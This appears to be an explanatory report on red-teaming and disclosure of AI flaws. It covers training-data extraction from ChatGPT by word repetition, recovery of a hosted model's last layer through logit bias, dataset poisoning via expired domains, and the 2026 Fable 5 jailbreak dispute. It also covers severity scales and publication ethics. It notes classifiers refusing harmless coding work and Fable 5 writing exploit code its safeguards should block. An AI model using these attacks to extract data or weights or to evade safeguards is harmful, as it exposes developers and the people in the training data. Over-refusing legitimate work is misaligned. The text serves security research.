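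The attack that worked was to ask the model to repeat a single word indefinitely. After a few hundred repetitions, the model often began to produce unrelated text, as a model without chat training might. Much of this was nonsense, but some was copied directly from the training data. The model reproduced such passages about 150 times as often as it did without the attack, which implies roughly 3 per cent of its output. Nasr and colleagues suspect that a long run of one token acts like the marker that separates documents during training, after which a model starts afresh. This explanation is still a guess, because they found signs of the effect in LLaMA 7B, an open model, but repetition didn't make that model release training data.

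OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team checked ChatGPT's output against nine terabytes of text from four public collections. To rule out coincidence, they set the threshold for a match at 50 tokens in a row. This was double the 25-token limit they found on overlaps between recent news articles and older text, apart from quotations. The method undercounts copied text because the collections don't contain everything ChatGPT learned from. When the team searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, compared with 70 in the collections.

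Researchers spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 different passages of its training data, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included whole poems, program code and the contact details of dozens of people. The team checked 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9 per cent contained personal information from the training data. With a bigger budget, they would have extracted more text, about a gigabyte in total if ChatGPT follows the same curve as one of the open models.

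The team discovered the attack on 11 July 2023 and told OpenAI on 30 August. They waited 90 days, a standard period in computer security, and published on 28 November. In early August, other people noticed the strange effect of repetition, and at least one posted about it, but they didn't realise the output was training data.

SC Media's *What can you get for $200?* reports that OpenAI issued a patch. According to Security Affairs, the patch stopped this exploit but left the memorised text in the model. A filter can catch requests for endless repetition, but another prompt may still make the model output the same passages.

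The attack also showed that chat training can hide memorisation without removing it. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave the model the beginning of each. It completed only 3.5 per cent correctly, although it had produced all of them under attack. A related OpenAI model without the chat training completed 75 per cent. An ordinary privacy test of ChatGPT would therefore have detected almost no memorisation, much as a gradient attack misses the flaws in a defence that masks its gradients. The team also extracted training data from every open model it tested, and larger models generally reproduced more.

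### The last layer of a hosted model

Companies that sell access to a model through an API, an interface for other programs, normally keep its weights secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of weights from each of two OpenAI models by sending queries that any customer could send.

A language model turns a prompt p into a list of h numbers, g(p). Its last layer multiplies that list by a table of weights, W, to get a raw score for each of the l tokens it knows:

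z = W · g(p)

The model's width, h, is much smaller than l. One version of LLaMA, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Every list of scores is a combination of the same h columns of W, so the lists occupy only h dimensions. If h were 2 and l were 3, each list would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. An attacker who plotted enough of them would see from the plane that the width was 2.

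For a real model, the attacker collects more than h lists of scores and uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, to count the directions in which they vary. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the count was 2,047. On GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, it was 757, and the team found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. The same calculation yields W multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix. The scores can't fully determine that matrix, because matching changes earlier in the model can cancel changes to W.

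No commercial API returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and let users add a bias to the score of any token they chose. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside the usual leader. A log probability is a score minus an amount that is the same for every token, so that amount disappears when the attacker subtracts one log probability from another:

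zᵢ − z₀ = yᵢ − y₀ − B

Here yᵢ is the log probability of one of the four biased tokens and y₀ is that of the leader, both measured after the bias B is applied. If B is 20, yᵢ is −0.5 and y₀ is −12, the token's true score is 8.5 below the leader's. The attacker learns four scores from each query and repeats the process for other tokens and prompts.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
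|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team took weights from only two models, both small, for under $20. Finding just the width of a GPT-3.5 model cost a few hundred dollars. The other costs are estimates because the team chose not to extract those layers, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI had given permission in advance and confirmed the results were correct. It asked the team not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths, and the team deleted the data.

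The team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. They had the idea in 2020, but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and some that might be vulnerable to a variant. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out later that month. Both companies restricted queries that combine a bias with log probabilities. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can still work out the scores by adjusting the bias until the model's top token changes.

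The flaw came from a network shape that most language models share. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, but Anthropic's models were not, because Anthropic's API had never let users set a bias. The method can't recover deeper layers, because they are not linear, and the team knew of no immediate harm from exposing the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness at about the same time.

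### Expired domains in image datasets

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and would raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. But when a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address, and the dataset will still pair that address with the old caption. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied ten datasets with this weakness in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). They found that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Another dataset, COYO-700M, was already vulnerable when it was released, because some domains had expired during the year it took to collect.

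The team bought six expired domains for each dataset to see whether people still downloaded the pictures. The team answered requests with an error message instead of an image, so it poisoned nothing. Over six months it counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, about one in 400,000, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. A second version made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsuitable more than 90 per cent of the time. These attacks needed pictures with particular captions, and the team allowed up to $1,000 for the domains. The $60 figure therefore covers getting altered pictures into the dataset, but not producing these effects.

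Developers had accepted unchecked web data partly because neural networks cope well with random errors in their training sets. The experiment shows that this tolerance doesn't extend to deliberately chosen errors, as is also the case with noise in photographs.

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, but they don't mention a waiting period in their account of the disclosure. Six of the datasets now include a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The team also added a hash check to the most popular download program. The check stops the attack, but it also rejects pictures with harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, so a user who turned on the check would lose more than half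 of the pictures still online. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

The team looked for signs that someone had already used the attack on two of the datasets and found none. They also warned Wikipedia about a related problem. Wikipedia copies its articles for public download in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, and the copy will keep the edit even if a moderator soon reverses it. The team estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles. Holding each copy back for a day and adding moderators' corrections before releasing it would remove most of these edits.

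### Bug bounties

Carlini's teams could reach the right people easily, and one author of the 2024 paper worked at OpenAI. Most outsiders have to report flaws through a public form or an email address. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws privately and follow the programme's rules.

OpenAI started its bug bounty in April 2023 with a top reward of $20,000. Soon afterwards, Fortune (2023) reported that 14 flaws had earned an average of $1,287.50, with most payments between $200 and $300. OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025 and to nearly $172,000, for exceptional critical flaws, in November 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). The company also announced a "security sprint" in which outside researchers will work with AI tools. The maximum has grown more than eightfold, but it is a poor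 guide to what a typical report earns, since the average payment in 2023 was about 6 per cent of the maximum at the time.

These rewards are for security flaws, such as a way into other people's accounts. A report that a model gives dangerous advice may not qualify, because it doesn't involve a security breach. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Anthropic runs its own programme through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties.

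A bounty can keep a flaw from the public as well as from attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to five biology questions. Only vetted applicants could take part, and a non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, reply and finding. The company would learn about a successful jailbreak, but other developers whose models had the same weakness might not. OpenAI (2025) adopted a more open policy for ordinary security flaws. When outsiders report one, the company assigns it a number in CVE, the software industry's public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

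### Legal risk and safe harbours

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that the terms of service for most leading models prohibited jailbreaks and other attempts to get around safeguards, whatever the purpose. A company could close the account of a researcher who was looking for flaws, or sue.

Two American laws create most of the legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or exceeds that authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who bypasses the technical protection on copyrighted work. Violating either law can also lead to criminal charges. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and research on bias or harmful advice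 may not count as security research.

Most of the paper's examples from AI research involve closed accounts, not lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures. Replacement accounts cost him hundreds of dollars. Longpre and colleagues also report that some researchers avoided sensitive subjects or shared results only with friends. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who already did such research, so it can't show how many others the rules deterred.

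Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company agrees not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. The researcher must report flaws promptly, respect other users' privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. Meta and Anthropic already protected some security research, but reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues object that this lets a company withdraw the protection when it dislikes the findings.

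The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. A company could let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance, and could then trace any misuse to the body that approved the researcher. Or it could offer an open appeals process after a suspension.

To keep criminals from gaining protection by calling themselves researchers, Longpre and colleagues would make it depend on what a person had done. Anyone who misused the model or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. A company can waive only its own claims, so it can't make it legal for a tester to generate images that the criminal law forbids. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to protect that work separately.

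OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. A year later, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) still asked developers for legal protection and for bounties that covered more than security.

### One report for several developers

Attacks transfer between models, so a single flaw may affect many companies. Carlini's team had to work out which services to warn about the attack on the last layer. Longpre and Appel summarise a proposal from 34 researchers to make this easier. The person who finds a flaw would fill in a standard report with the system's name and version, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For harmful replies, the report would also state how often they appear, so that the developer could tell whether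 the failure is rare or regular. A new coordination centre would send the report to every affected company and, for sensitive flaws, decide how long to delay making them public.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a working version of part of this plan. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know which systems existed, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

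FLARE-AI is a single online form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine which questions come next. If the report involves abuse material, which may be illegal even to possess, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and ends there. Otherwise it produces a machine-readable report that the person can send to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The system keeps no central store of reports, which would be an attractive target for attackers.

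Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped with the design, and several organisations have promised to connect their own systems to it. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The design leaves the reporter to decide when to publish, whereas the 2025 proposal gave that decision to the coordination centre.

### How Transluce decides whom to tell first

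Organisations that test models regularly need a standing rule for reporting the flaws they find. AEF-1, a standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, requires independent evaluators to publish one. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, sets different rules for security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, counts a reproducible problem as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and the developer could feasibly make a specific fix. Only the most serious weaknesses in a model's safeguards qualify, such as universal jailbreaks and those that help with biological or computer attacks.

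Transluce generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first, then publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer because the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem. If other models may share the vulnerability, Transluce may warn their developers too. Carlini's teams allowed 90 days. Under Transluce's rule, the attack on OpenAI's last layer would have become public before the company changed its API on 3 March 2024, unless the two sides had agreed to an extension.

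Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing behavioural flaws, such as flattery, deception, manipulation and bad responses to people in a mental-health crisis. These flaws often have no quick fix, so a delay would achieve little. They also tend to harm people in ordinary use, without any attacker. Publishing them lets customers choose a safer product and gives attackers little help, whereas publishing an unpatched jailbreak could help attackers immediately.

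Some flaws don't fit neatly into either group. OpenAI could block requests to repeat a word, which makes that exploit look like a security vulnerability, but nobody had an equally specific fix for the memorisation behind it.

Transluce also allows itself several exceptions. It may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when the model's weights are public and no developer can patch every copy. It may withhold some attack prompts from the developer to test later whether a repair works on prompts the developer hasn't seen. A confidentiality agreement with a developer may override the normal rules. Transluce may also publish without warning if a developer has a record of retaliating against researchers or offers them no safe harbour. This gives companies a reason to adopt the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024.

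## The Fable 5 jailbreak report and the suspension of June 2026

Most disclosure policies assume that whoever finds a flaw will report it to the developer, who then decides how to fix it. In June 2026, a jailbreak report about Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, reached the US government. Three days after the model's release, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and the company switched the model off for everyone. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes this as apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

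### From release to return

Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 went to the general public with safety classifiers in place. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A broad enough jailbreak of Fable 5 could in principle have given any user those abilities.

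| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By 12 June | The government learns that Amazon researchers have got past some of Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives an export-control directive and disables both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
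| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Anthropic's posts don't give the date of the Amazon report or explain how it reached officials.

The directive covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by shutting out Americans too. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models* calls this the first known use of export-control powers to remove AI software, rather than chips or other hardware, from public access. Mythos 5 remained limited to vetted US organisations after the controls ended.

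### What the administration and Anthropic said

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said in defense of the administration that a trusted partner had found a serious way past the safeguards, and that Anthropic would neither fix it nor withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official who also blamed the company's response to the problem and said that talks about a fix were continuing.

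Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the day of the directive. The company had watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and it said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no leading developer could release a new model if regulators treated every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall.

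On 30 June, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. By then, the company had compared Fable 5 with weaker models, and those that could find the same vulnerabilities included Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

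Anthropic is the only source for these comparisons and for the claims that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The claim that Anthropic refused to fix the bypass comes only from the administration. Anthropic blocked the technique before the controls ended, so a fix was possible, but this doesn't show what the company had said before 12 June.

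Outside reporting gives some support to the claim that Anthropic wouldn't withdraw the model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Neither of Anthropic's two posts mentions such requests.

The two sides were already on bad terms. In February, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Record cites CNBC's report that Tom Brown, another co-founder, took over the June negotiations because Amodei had become a political target. This gave each side a reason to doubt the other's account, but it does not show that the security concern was insincere.

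### Outside critics and the government's testers

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, assessed the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. According to The Record, she found that the researchers had used code containing publicly known vulnerabilities and flaws planted for the test. Anthropic treated the technique as a minor jailbreak, but Moussouris did not consider it a bypass at all. She argued that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that no developer could remove that ability without making the model less useful to defenders.

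Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, which more than 100 security professionals signed. They argued that Chinese models with downloadable weights were only months behind the best American ones, so the order deprived defenders of a tool while their adversaries caught up. The signatories included executives from Nvidia, Adobe and Google. Google is a Glasswing partner, so not all of the signatories were disinterested.

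Others objected to how the government had acted. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Padilla pointed out that the same office was allowing exports of advanced AI chips to China. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, introduced Anthropic's statement with "Well this is nuts". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

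In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave criticises how developers handle jailbreak reports, drawing on experience at FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Gleave reports that companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee to act. This general complaint can't confirm what Sacks said about Fable 5, but the behaviour Gleave describes is similar.

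The Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic's announcement, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributes this assessment to the company. If Anthropic reported it accurately, the department's own specialists thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate in its directive. However, strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, and the quoted assessment doesn't cover how serious the Amazon finding was.

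FAR.AI's failed attacks on Fable 5 are weak evidence about the version that Amazon's researchers tested, because *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which reported them, appeared on 29 July, four weeks after the repaired model returned.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic's safety classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, a practice the company calls a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score at least 70. If the developer blocks everything from 40 upwards, rather than from 70, a trick that lowers scores by 20 points still can't get a harmful request through, because a score of 70 only falls to 50. The trick would let through a request that scores 55, but that request was probably harmless.

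Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model, and says that every jailbreak reported by 30 June reached only into this margin or slightly beyond it. It distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from universal ones and from narrow harmful ones, which unblock a single dangerous behaviour.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9 per cent, which would mean up to ten times fewer failures. Even a 1 per cent failure rate matters if attackers can keep trying, but Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help them. The figure applies only to the reported technique, not to adaptive attacks on the new classifier.

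Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but its announcement doesn't include a figure. Even a low error rate can affect many legitimate users because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 out of ten million requests come from attackers, and a classifier blocks 99 of those but also one in every 1,000 harmless requests. It would refuse about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 100 for every attack it stopped. Even before the repair, security professionals had complained that Fable 5 refused much of their defensive work.

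When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. The repair therefore stopped Fable 5 from producing the reported output, but users may still have been able to get it from Opus 4.8. If the output was dangerous, as the administration claimed, the repair was incomplete. Anthropic says the output was harmless, in which case the extra refusals added little security.

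Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. The Record calls it a bug bounty, but according to Gleave it pays nothing. Researchers do not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and can publish in coordination with the company, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty kept every finding confidential. Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

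### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies and governments can use a standard called the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to give each software flaw a numerical severity score. Anthropic argued that jailbreaks needed a similar standard, because developers had no agreed way to decide which to fix first and governments had no agreed way to decide when to step in. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* highlights the proposal for security practitioners to study and compares it with two decades of experience in scoring software flaws.

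After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
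| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

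Capability gain is about skill in hacking, and ease of weaponisation is about skill in using language models. A prompt that anyone can copy would score high for ease but low for gain if its output is useful only to beginners. Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain. If a model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify those two.

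The sum of the four scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no quick repair exists, or if an attacker could combine it with other known weaknesses.

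### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw was in Log4j, a logging tool built into a vast number of programs.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large. If the technique had worked only on that one vulnerability, it would have scored 0 for breadth, which would have lowered the total. Reviewers could still have raised the final level because the model had found a critical, previously unknown flaw in software used worldwide.

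Suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same output. The tools available to everyone else have improved, and Log4Shell is now famous and detected by every scanner, so the attacker's capability gain is 0. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if the prompt is all over the internet and works the first time.

A CJS level is therefore a judgement as of a particular date and can become outdated. The level can also rise, because publishing a secret technique increases the technique's discoverability score.

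### Why the parties could still disagree

If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the outputs in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and the finding scores CJS-0. An official could accept the comparisons and still reject that score, because a test on easy vulnerabilities, which weak and strong models can both handle, can't show what the technique would do with hard ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes cover only the vulnerabilities and the exploit in the report. According to CyberScoop, officials concluded from the report that more dangerous jailbreaks would soon follow.

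Anthropic's best reply is that getting a borderline request past a classifier doesn't imply success with a plainly harmful one, and that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. But Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually.

Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop includes exploit development, along with any search for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. So when the model produced the exploit in June, it did something its safeguards were supposed to prevent. But the lapse didn't matter under the severity scale, because eight other models could do the same thing. The administration could cite the list and Anthropic could cite the scale, and both would have their facts right.

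The scale also measures only what a jailbreak adds to existing dangers. If ten public models can already find an unpatched flaw in a hospital's software, a jailbreak that lets an eleventh find it adds little risk, but the hospital is still vulnerable. Each new release raises this baseline, so a company's earlier models can lower the severity rating of jailbreaks in its later ones. Five of the eight models in the exploit comparison were Anthropic's own. A developer deciding which reported jailbreak to fix first needs to know the added risk, whereas a government may care more about the total.

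Finally, Sacks complained about Anthropic's conduct as well as the jailbreak, and a severity score cannot show whether a company refused to fix a problem. Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures immediately for the worst class of jailbreaks, but its draft doesn't specify the level at which a government should suspend a model. It also doesn't specify who decides the score when the developer and whoever found the jailbreak disagree, as in the situation Gleave describes.

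### What became of the scale

The natural next place to take the draft was the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which leading developers work together on safety. In congressional testimony on 4 June, its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. Four of these companies were outside the original dispute, although Google and Microsoft were already helping Anthropic with its draft. The Forum's *Publications* page still listed no severity framework on 10 September. That month, OpenAI announced that it was working with other firms on a common system.

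*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. In under five months, the idea had gone from Anthropic's draft to a proposal by an industry body that includes Anthropic's main rivals. Anthropic had wanted a standard that governments would use too, but the Forum's members are all companies, and its proposal doesn't bind the officials who decide whether to suspend a model.

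## Arguments and formal models on when to publish an attack

A severity scale can help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but whoever found the jailbreak still has to decide whether and when to publish it. Publication warns the people who depend on a flawed system and lets other researchers build on the result, but it also gives attackers a method. Researchers who weigh these effects often disagree because they have different systems in mind.

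### Carlini's rule about patches

Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, arranges flaws by how easy they are to fix. A bug in a website is at the easy end. Once the owner corrects the code on the server, nobody can exploit the bug, so Carlini would give the owner time before publishing. A break in AES, a cipher used across the internet, is at the other end. Engineers could switch to a new cipher, but anyone who had already downloaded AES-encrypted files could still read them. Waiting would not protect those files, and people would keep encrypting new ones with a broken cipher, so Carlini would publish almost immediately.

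Whether to delay publishing an attack depends largely on whether the flaw can be fixed, and how soon. Suppose attackers who find an unpublished flaw on their own cause one break-in a day, and the owner needs 90 days to fix it. Waiting for the fix then allows 90 break-ins. If publication raises the rate to ten a day, publishing at once leads to fewer break-ins only if the publicity gets the flaw fixed in under nine days. If no fix will ever come, waiting for one only adds to the number of people who rely on the system.

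Carlini's team gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing an attack that extracts training data from ChatGPT, because OpenAI could change its API in response. Carlini publishes most other extraction methods as soon as they work. A delay would not protect data in models already released, and someone might train another model on private data in the meantime.

One of Carlini's own cases fits the rule less well. As a first-year student at Berkeley, Carlini found a way to change other students' enrolment records if they visited a particular web page. The fix was simple in principle, but everyone who had built the system had left the university. Carlini kept the flaw secret for four years because anyone could have exploited it at once and the students had no other way to enrol. Publishing a flaw that nobody will fix soon helps only if the people at risk can act on the warning.

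A flaw may also be one example of a wider weakness. In an early paper, Carlini found that more than half of the Chrome extensions studied were open to attack. Carlini reported each flaw and let the developers fix it, but still published the paper because other developers would keep making the same kind of mistake. Many jailbreaks pose the same problem, since a developer can block one prompt without fixing the underlying weakness.

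### The dispute over Glaze

Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago built Glaze to protect artists who don't want others to train image generators on their work. The artist adds adversarial noise to a picture before posting it, and a model trained on such pictures is supposed to turn out badly. In effect, the artist uses data poisoning as a defence. Carlini and colleagues found that fairly simple techniques remove the noise, which leaves the pictures good for training.

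Carlini places Glaze near AES, among the systems that can't be fixed after an attack. An artist can't update copies of a picture that other people have saved. Someone who wants to train on protected pictures can download them and wait until researchers break the protection. A second version of Glaze might stop the first attack, but it wouldn't protect pictures already posted with the first version. Carlini's team sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors but didn't delay publication to wait for a fix.

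Carlini wrote the post in reply to messages from Zhao on a public chat server with 15,000 members. By Carlini's account, Zhao accused Carlini of not caring about people or about improving security. Carlini admits to attacking systems mainly for the pleasure of solving puzzles, but also considers the work important, because nobody can fix a defence without knowing that it is broken. This is Carlini's side of the quarrel, and whether early publication helped artists does not depend on either side's motives.

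A supporter of Glaze could object that Carlini compares publishing now with publishing later, but not with never publishing. In a hypothetical case, a million protected pictures are online, and artists add 10,000 a week until they learn that the tool is broken. People who work out the attack for themselves will copy 5 per cent of the pictures, and publication would raise the share copied to 10 per cent.

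| Decision | Protected pictures online | Pictures copied |
|---|---|---|
| Publish today | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Publish after 12 weeks | 1,120,000 | 112,000 |
| Still secret after 50 weeks | 1,500,000 | 75,000 |
| Still secret after 200 weeks | 3,000,000 | 150,000 |
| Someone else publishes after 50 weeks | 1,500,000 | 150,000 |

With these invented figures, waiting 12 weeks does more harm than publishing today, as Carlini argues. Staying silent does less harm than either for the first 100 weeks, provided that nobody else publishes. If the attack is as simple as Carlini says, many people could find it themselves, so publishing it would add few copies and it would not stay secret for long.

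A short delay might also have let Zhao's group release a better version on the day the attack became public, so that artists had something to switch to. But pictures protected by the new version would be exposed to the next attack in the same way, because a copier can save them and wait for it.

### Who gains from the knowledge

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, consider when to publish across AI research as a whole. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also appealed to practices in software security. One of two master's students who rebuilt GPT-2 pointed out that people who find software flaws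 often wait only about a month before disclosing them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that either side could borrow these customs without checking whether AI resembles software in relevant ways.

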